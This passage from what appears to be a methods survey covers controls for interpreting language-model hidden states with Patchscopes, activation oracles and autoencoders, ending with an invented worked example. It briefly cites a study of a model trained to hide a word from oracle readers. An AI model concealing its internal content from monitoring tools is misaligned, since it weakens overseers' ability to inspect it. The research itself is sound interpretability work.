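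Li and colleagues checked how much this rule helps in the shuffled version of PersonaQA, where Patchscopes had seemed to recover some favourite sports and board games. They asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times with different random seeds, without giving it any hidden states, and again accepted a correct answer in any output. The third column of figures comes from a separate experiment, in which the inspected model had learned the original facts but they still scored answers against the shuffled ones.

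| Attribute | States from a model that learned the shuffled facts | No states, 32 attempts | States from a model that learned the original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Most of the apparent success with sports and games can therefore be achieved without a hidden state. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the chat model's long-winded answers, which is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Guesses from different seeds may also vary more or less than guesses from different layers.

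The last column is a closer match because it keeps the method, the names and the number of attempts the same and changes only what the inspected model had learned. Accuracy hardly changed, so very little of any advantage the states gave over plain guessing came from the facts that Patchscopes was supposed to find.

One remedy is to choose a single target layer using separate examples. Another is to report both how often a single description contains the right word and how often at least one in a set of four does, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues do. The second figure suits an auditor who reads all four descriptions, as long as the control also gets four attempts.

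### Giving a reader only the text

The text-only baseline gives a model the source text and the question but not the hidden state. If it scores as well as the method that reads the state, the state isn't needed to answer the question, as with the attribute questions about currencies and athletes. The result also depends on which model reads the text.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B for a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was given either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states from that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, so the hidden states provided information that it couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen, so an auditor with a stronger model could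 have found that information without any hidden states.

Hidden states should be able to help more with questions about what a model would do in other circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

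They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the test also let it use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the inspected model. None of these tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two models inspected. The tools changed its predictions, but they misled it about as much as they helped. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, so they mostly left out how the model used the feature.

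### Checking the wording and the reader

Paraphrasing the target prompt changes the question while keeping the hidden state fixed. If the answer changes, as it did for the New Zealand coin, it depends on the wording. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from a quirk of one phrase, but the reader can still make the same wrong guess every time.

An empty or wrong answer needs a different check, because the reader may be unable to report what the state contains. *Committed Before Reasoning* tests this with states whose content the researchers already know. Bazzani and Mossing instead inserted the content themselves. They added vectors for 58 known concepts to the inspected model at layer 12 and looked for the concepts in the descriptions. Their standard autoencoder named the concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, even though it had been trained on layer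 24. A reading from layer 24 alone could therefore miss a concept known to be present earlier in the same run.

Testing a different reader on the same hidden states can show that the first reader misses information they contain. In one setting of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word in 94% of cases, while oracles trained on a model that hides the same word named it in 35%.

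### Changing the state in the original run

As with probes, none of these controls shows that the inspected model uses the information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) also makes this point. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher keeps the source prompt the same, changes the hidden state in the original run and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading predicts.

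Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and the original description, the change to the model's state is

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A random direction of the same length is the natural placebo for the vector. The text of the description needs a placebo too. *VERS* (2026) edits descriptions at points where a model is about to recheck its work on a maths problem, and with tuned strengths this saved 30% to 35% of the tokens on 400 questions. But the paper acknowledges that it didn't test generic hand-written texts. A vector built from a stock sentence about finishing quickly might have worked just as well, without any reading of the state.

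The opposite test removes information. *Steering the Language Axis* does this by deleting the part of the state that lies along a direction $d$ of length 1, measured from the average state $\mu$:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot d\big)\, d$$

If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that part. If the behaviour persists, the information may still matter, because other positions or layers can hold copies.

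Measuring behaviour can also mislead. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question in which A means "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". An intervention that produces more C answers may have strengthened the idea of "expected", the letter C or the third row. Repeating the intervention with the labels rearranged separates these possibilities.

A researcher without access to the hidden states can still edit the source text. The early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the mention of vodka wasn't the cause. This fitted the descriptions of the hidden states, which had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

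### One reading through all the controls

In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen after a twelve-hour shift on the ward?" A researcher takes the hidden state at the last token, inserts it into "The occupation of x is" at one target layer chosen in advance, and samples 100 answers. The occupation is "nurse" in 58 of them, often followed by "at a hospital".

| Control | Result | What one may conclude |
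|---|---|---|
| Untouched placeholder | "Nurse" in 3 of 100 answers | The prompt alone rarely gives this answer |
| Random vector of the same length | 2 of 100 | A mere disturbance doesn't produce it |
| States from unrelated messages | 5 of 100 | It isn't a stock answer to any real state |
| State from "a twelve-hour shift cleaning the ward" | 49 of 100 | The state may represent only hospital work, with the reader adding a common job |
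| Relevancy score | 0.55 for "nurse", 0.02 for "hospital" | "Nurse" depends on the state; "hospital" would follow "nurse" anyway |
| Two paraphrases of the target prompt | 55 and 52 of 100 | The exact wording isn't the cause |
| Source text and question, no state | 71 of 100 | Anyone who has the message can make the same guess |

The researcher chose a single target layer. If they had accepted "nurse" from any of 32 layers, the untouched placeholder, with its 3% hit rate, would have produced at least one hit about 62% of the time, assuming independent outputs. That is more than the 58% obtained with the state.

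The message about cleaning changes the interpretation most. It suggests that the state mainly represents a hospital, even though "hospital" has a relevancy score close to zero. The score is low because the word "nurse" appears before "hospital" in both runs.

The causal test requires a behaviour that the reading predicts. The chatbot uses unexplained medical terms in 40 of 100 replies to the original message, which would make sense if it takes the user for a nurse. The researcher averages the states from messages by people who say they are nurses, subtracts the average for office workers, and removes the resulting direction from the state in the original run. Unexplained medical terms then appear in 14 of 100 replies, compared with 39 when the researcher removes a random direction instead. The chatbot therefore uses something that distinguishes nurses from office workers.

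The hospital could again explain this. The researcher repeats the test, this time removing the direction that separates nurses from hospital cleaners, and the terms still appear in 38 of 100 replies. In a positive control, removing this direction does change replies to users who say they are nurses, so the test can detect an effect when there is one. The researcher can report that the chatbot represents the user as someone connected with a hospital and adjusts its language to that, but there is no good evidence that it represents the user as a nurse.
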